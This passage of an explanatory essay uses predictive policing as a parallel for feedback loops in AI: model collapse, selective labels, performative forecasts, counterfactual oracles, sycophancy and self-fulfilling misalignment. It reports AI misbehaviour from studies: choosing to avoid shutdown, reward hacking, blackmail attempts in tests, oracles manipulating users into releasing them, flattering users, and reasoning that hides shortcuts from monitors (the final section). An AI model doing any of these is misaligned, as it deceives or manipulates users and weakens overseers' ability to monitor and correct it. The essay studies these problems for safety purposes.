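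Keeping all the old data makes this correction far slower. If the pool keeps everything from earlier rounds and 10 percent of each round's additions are human text, halving the gap again takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as the model has already been through. Accumulation still helps when the first model is good, because old data protect it from later random errors. But old data also preserve the errors of a bad first model. Police departments usually start with a bad model, and the corrected urn recovered faster from Oakland's lopsided records when it discarded the old ones.

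### When a bias grows

Hardt cites Taori and Hashimoto (2023) among researchers who worry that these loops will amplify what a model already does. Whether a bias grows depends partly on how the model chooses its outputs. Suppose that 60 percent of the captions on photos of cooks describe a woman, and a model captions new photos in which the cook's face is hidden. If it chooses at random in the same proportions, about 60 percent of the new captions will describe a woman and the bias will stay about the same. If it always gives the most likely answer, all of the new captions will describe a woman. In that case, if each round adds as many captions to the training data as there were originally, the share describing a woman rises to 80 percent after one round and 92 percent after four.

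The experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* drew outputs at random, and the paper leaves models that generate data without randomness to future work. Its reassuring result therefore may not extend to a system that always publishes its most likely answer. The urn and the ranked patrol map differ in the same way, since the urn draws at random and the map always puts the highest-ranked areas first.

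### Models that choose their own training examples

Some newer systems use the current model to generate and select its next training examples. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, studied a small version of such a "self-evolving" system. A language model could answer questions in a fast mode or a slow mode, and a separate program, the router, chose between them. The router chose five times for each question, and each answer was scored for correctness, with a small penalty for length. The router then trained on the mode that had produced the best answer. A mode it hadn't tried on a question couldn't be selected for training, just as police can't make arrests on a block they don't patrol.

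The feedback was mild. The router began by using each mode half the time and settled on using the slow mode 53 percent of the time, while the average score rose from 0.483 to 0.500. Near that point, a small change to one version of the router changed the next version by only about 7 percent as much. It probably helped that each mode always had at least a 10 percent chance of selection, much like a reserve of random patrols, and that the score depended on whether the answer was correct, which the router couldn't change.

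But the router settled far from the best policy. On mathematics problems, the slow mode scored 0.71 on average and the fast mode 0.11, yet the final router used the slow mode only 56 percent of the time and scored 0.45. If it had used the slow mode 90 percent of the time, the most the design allowed, it would have scored about 0.65. Training penalised large parameters, which probably held the router close to an even split. Hardt recommends a similar penalty to make retraining converge, but in this experiment the stability seems to have lowered the score substantially. The experiment also kept the language model fixed, so it doesn't show what happens when retraining changes the model's own knowledge.

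### Writing that predicts how AI will behave

Language models learn from novels about rogue computers and from research papers about how an AI might deceive its developers. Some researchers suspect that this teaches models to behave like the AIs they read about, an idea known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, says in Transformer's article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that it is still "pretty hypothetical".

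A preliminary experiment at Anthropic supports the basic mechanism. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed the tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to exploit flaws in how its developers score a task. Training on these documents could make the behaviour more or less common, even though they contained no demonstrations of it.

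Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and varied only the text about AI. They then asked each model 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do in a given situation, with an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown, as the options. For 2,671 of the questions, they had generated thousands of documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well or badly. The other 1,503 had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

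| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Natural amount plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Natural amount plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which carried over to questions they didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is weaker. Adding them raised the rate of misaligned choices only from 45 to 51 percent, and not at all on the other questions. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so both rates could come from models with little preference either way. The drop to 31 and 22 percent after Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI is better evidence of harm.

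Companies train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave their models a simple version of that training and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had seen good examples still chose the misaligned action less often, 9 percent of the time compared with 34 percent for the model with the natural mix. Surprisingly, the model with extra bad examples also chose it less often than the natural-mix model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already seen it. But when they added the bad examples only late in the initial training, some of the increase in misaligned choices remained after the further training. They trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting on a real task.

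These experiments test whether text affects behaviour. A feedback loop also requires the behaviour to produce new text, which happens when researchers publish their tests. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes Anthropic researchers who saw signs that data from earlier alignment papers had influenced a model's behaviour. In May, The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic traced Claude's attempts at blackmail in tests to internet text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation". Later models may in turn learn from that article.

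No one has measured a full cycle of this loop. A warning about misaligned AI can give a model a bad example, but it can also lead developers to prevent the behaviour, which would make the prediction self-negating. Tice and colleagues' questions came from such warnings, and the documents that reduced misaligned choices most also came from them indirectly. Adding those documents worked about as well whether or not other text about AI was removed, so developers may not need to choose between open discussion of the risks and well-behaved models.

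### What developers can keep, label and try out

Recommender systems lose information in nearly the same way as patrol software, since a restaurant that gets no visits produces no data, however good it is. Fybish and Susnjak call the general form of this problem a sampling feedback loop, in which a group can supply less and less of the training data until it disappears. Model collapse can happen even when no group is neglected in this way, because rare phrases vanish by chance. A larger sample delays that loss. If each generation in the earlier example wrote 100,000 sentences instead of 1,000, the rare phrase would appear about 100 times and almost certainly survive ten generations. By contrast, sending more officers to the same few blocks would reveal nothing about the rest of the city.

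Language-model developers also have an archive from before the loop began, which police departments lack. Text written before generative models became common has its own biases, but those models didn't cause them. Police records have depended on where officers went for as long as there have been patrols, so keeping the oldest records can preserve the original error.

Correcting new data is easiest for recommenders. A platform can log what it showed each user and, if it chooses items partly at random, each item's chance of selection. It could then reweight clicks the way Ensign and colleagues' filter corrects arrest data. Few police agencies have released comparable records of their patrols. Developers who collect text from the web are closer to the position of the police, because they often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a page. Filtering by topic is easier. Tice and colleagues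 used a list of blocked terms that flagged 9.3 percent of their main training data, but such a list can't separate human writing about AI from model-generated writing on the same subject.

Exploration is also easier for a platform, since viewers can swipe past a video they don't want. But it has side effects. In the sleep-reminder experiment, a single extra clip raised night-time use for two months.

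## AI systems judged on outcomes they influence

A forecast that changes its own data also changes the results of any test based on those data. Suppose a patrol map marks 20 of a city's 100 cells, and all the cells have the same amount of drug dealing. The department scores the map by the share of drug arrests that fall inside the marked cells. If officers spread their time evenly across the city, the score is about 20 percent. If they spend half their time in the marked cells, it rises to 50 percent, and if they spend nearly all of it there, the score approaches 100 percent. The map contains no information about dealing, but it seems more accurate the more closely officers follow it. The Markup's test in Plainfield avoided this problem only because officers there almost never visited the areas marked by the forecasts.

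### Outcomes that nobody sees

The same difficulty affects many systems that help people make decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where courts use software to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime if released. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns from. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) adds lending and hiring, where banks and employers see outcomes only for the people they accept.

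Suppose a bank's model gives 500 applicants a 90 percent chance of repaying and another 500 a 60 percent chance. The bank lends only to applicants with at least a 75 percent chance. In the first group, 450 people repay, as forecast. In the second group, 425 people, or 85 percent, would have repaid, but nobody in that group gets a loan. Since 85 percent is above the bank's cutoff, the bank rejected half of all applicants by mistake. But its repayment records cover only the first group, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, and retraining on those records would not reveal the error.

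Weighting the records can correct arrest data, but it often doesn't help when a lender sees repayment only on the loans it approves. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection bias often fail in this kind of setting, even if the records contain everything that influenced the decision. If the lender rejects every applicant below a firm cutoff, for instance, there are no loans to those applicants to give extra weight to.

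Estimates can also be wrong if loan officers make exceptions. Suppose they lend to 50 people in the second group who impressed them in person, and 48 repay. Counting each of these loans ten times gives an estimate of 480 repayments out of 500, well above the true 425. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers cases like this, where the decision-maker knows something that isn't in the records. For certain measures of error, it can give only a range for an algorithm's performance. An exact figure requires assuming that everyone had some chance of being selected, and that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features.

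Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines what these differences can reveal when courts assign cases almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 percent of defendants, and 10 percent of those released miss their court date. If the judge had released everyone, between 9 and 19 percent would have missed it. Suppose a strict judge releases half, and 5 percent of those miss court. The strict judge's records alone would give a range of 2.5 to 52.5 percent. But random assignment gives both judges similar defendants, so the lenient judge's narrower range applies to both.

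Policing has a further problem, because its missing outcomes look like zeros. *Identification and Inference* writes the recorded outcome as

$$Y = Z\,Y^*$$

where $Y^*$ is the true outcome and $Z$ is 1 if somebody observed it and 0 if not. A bank knows $Z$, since it knows whom it rejected. A police database usually contains only $Y$. If it shows no drug sales on a block, there may have been no dealing or no patrol, and PredPol's formula treats both cases alike.

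### Systems that gain from changing their data

PredPol's algorithm fits a formula to past records each night. It does not compare the records that different maps would produce, so it does not choose maps for their effect on future records. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can score better by changing their data. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by making better predictions, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict.

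Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though it weren't there. They worry that a harmless-looking change in the training method could reveal it. To check for this, they built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests.

In one test, the system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions of zero have an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number every round adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the other, for a total of about 1.25. A system passes if it predicts zero for both anyway.

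Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error and ignores the effect on later rounds. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often failed. A copy that happens to predict above 0.5 later gets numbers that are easier to predict, so it scores well and the procedure copies it.

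The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a system plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. A system that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the systems to maximise only the current round's reward, so they should defect. Systems trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, did defect, but adding population-based training often led to cooperation.

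This happened even when the procedure selected the best copies after every round, without looking further ahead. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it collects the extra point. Q-learning, tested without a population of copies, failed in 10 of 30 runs, perhaps because of the same correlation. But it failed only when they gave it an artificial memory of a bad round of defection and started it as if it had just cooperated.

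They then simulated a recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in that type, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60 percent accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained normally, but below that level they caused less. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it can show only that the training method affects how much people change.

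The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each system to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a system that makes its environment easier passes the benefit to a competitor. This mostly restored the intended behaviour in both unit tests, but it did not noticeably reduce the changes in users in the recommender simulation. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the copies diverge and need different recommendations. Rotating patrol models among police districts would have the same problem from the start because the districts already differ.

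There seem to be no published replications with current language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) addresses a broader question by proposing a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make particular model traits more common.

A police department could create a similar incentive without changing its software's formula. If the department tried several versions in different districts and kept the one whose boxes contained the largest share of arrests, it would favour whichever version most influenced where officers went. Repeating this every year would be a slow form of population-based training.

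### Forecasters that can choose which answer comes true

The systems in these tests found the rewarded behaviour by trial and error, but a more capable forecaster might work it out in advance. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this possibility for oracles, which are proposed AI systems that only answer questions. Under a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, a forecaster normally gets its best average score by reporting the probability it believes. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated in 1956 that the theory of these rules assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event.

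In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is $p$, the chance of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all come true. The table also lists the two best forecasts at either end of the scale and gives the average squared error of each.

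| Published forecast of a run | Chance of a run after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster that only minimized its error would announce that a bank run was certain, which would make one very likely. As with the biased coin in the theory of performative prediction, an outcome is easier to predict when its probability is closer to 0 or 1. Accurate forecasts of 10 percent and 90 percent also have the same expected squared error, though the difference matters a great deal to the bank.

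*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model where users can audit the forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which only one forecast would come true but another scores better. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at the very edge of the scale.

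When forecasts of an event with two possible outcomes are scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the true chance by at most the strength of the forecaster's influence times the forecast's distance from 50 percent. If each percentage point added to the forecast moves the true chance by at most 0.2 points, a best-scoring forecast of 90 percent is at most 8 points off (0.2 × 40).

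For questions with two outcomes, a designer who knows the maximum strength of the influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But the rule has to reward accuracy much more at some probabilities than at others. If the true chance can move as much as the forecast does, and the designer wants an error below one percentage point, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their proof would weight accuracy at probabilities near 67 percent at least thousands of times as heavily as accuracy near 50 percent. An AI trained this way might forecast badly near 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar drawback, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

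The rule also lets the forecaster choose among honest answers. In the bank example, it would favour the forecast near 10 percent or the one near 90, depending on how the designer set it up. A designer who knew that a bank run was the worse outcome could choose the safer version of the rule, but on many questions nobody knows in advance which answer would lead to a better outcome.

With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This limit would apply to a forecast of which of several hundred city blocks will have the next crime. In 948 simulated questions with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts under squared error were wrong by an average of 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The simulated influences were random, so this figure isn't an estimate of any real system's error.

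Oesterheld and colleagues also consider retraining until the forecast is stable, instead of looking for the one that scores best. This leads to honest answers under suitable conditions, and it doesn't select among them to improve the score. But the starting point determines which answer comes true. In the bank example, a forecaster that started at 59 percent would gradually move to 10 percent, and one that started at 61 percent would move to 90 percent.

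### Scoring an answer only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a different solution, which removes the forecaster's influence from its score. They assume that an oracle is extremely intelligent and would manipulate its users into releasing it if this increased its reward. In their design, called the counterfactual oracle, a random draw occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and an automated system later scores it against the real outcome. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward.

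Because the oracle is rewarded only when its answer is hidden, it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this design as a diagram in which the effects of people reading the answer don't influence the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

This guarantee holds only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automated scoring. People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first might then predict their reaction to the second one's answer. The outcome has to be measurable even if nobody has read the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone must still test the treatment.

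The design also sacrifices accuracy when people read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing this raised the profit to 7.8. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate, because publishing it would have raised the profit to 10.5.

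The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only on hidden answers. If the draw hid 1 percent of answers, the oracle would need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which answers go unread only inside the system's planning model, so people can read every real one. The system's accuracy depends on how well that model represents a world in which no one reads the answers.

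This kind of forecast is often the most useful for warnings. People who ask an oracle about future risks want to know what will go wrong if they do nothing, and they hope to prevent it. A police department might want to know how many burglaries a block would have without extra patrols. It could score that forecast against victims' reports from days when officers didn't see the map.

For drug dealing, the department would need some random patrols as well as a hidden map, because the records would still depend on where officers went even if the map were hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design removes the answer's influence but relies on someone observing the outcome.

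### User approval and a sycophantic chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

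OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. None of them tested specifically for sycophancy, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data. The company later called this the wrong decision.

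The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. If users give agreeable answers better ratings, training makes the model more agreeable, and the change then looks like an improvement in the trial. A patrol model trained and tested on arrests has the same problem. OpenAI's testers also judged the answers separately, but the company gave their judgement less weight.

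Policing data mislead because patrols determine which offences the police see, whereas chatbot feedback can mislead because the answers directly affect the person who judges them. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system trained on human feedback could improve its score by changing people's preferences. But OpenAI doesn't report that the model did this. Users may simply have liked agreement already, and the new reward gave that preference more influence. There is also no evidence of a loop that grew over several rounds, since the company withdrew the update within days.

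OpenAI said in an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Ratings collected weeks later might be more informative, but the model would also have had more time to influence the people giving them. Former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI still says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It has promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials go well.

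### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during training. But features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

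Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If total shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, though we can't tell from two small runs how large the effect would be in other models.

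Patrol forecasts tend to add records in the places they mark, while Google's penalty removed evidence of the behaviour it was meant to discourage. Patrol software also isn't rewarded for changing the records, whereas training in Google's run directly rewarded the model for reasoning that didn't mention shortcuts. A closer police parallel would be a department that promoted officers for having few complaints on file, which might lead them to discourage complaints.

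Google could detect the change because it had the solutions as well as the reasoning, much as Lum and Isaac had a health survey to compare with Oakland's arrests. Google's remedy is to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. This gives up a possible way to discourage shortcuts, but it removes one source of training pressure to hide them.
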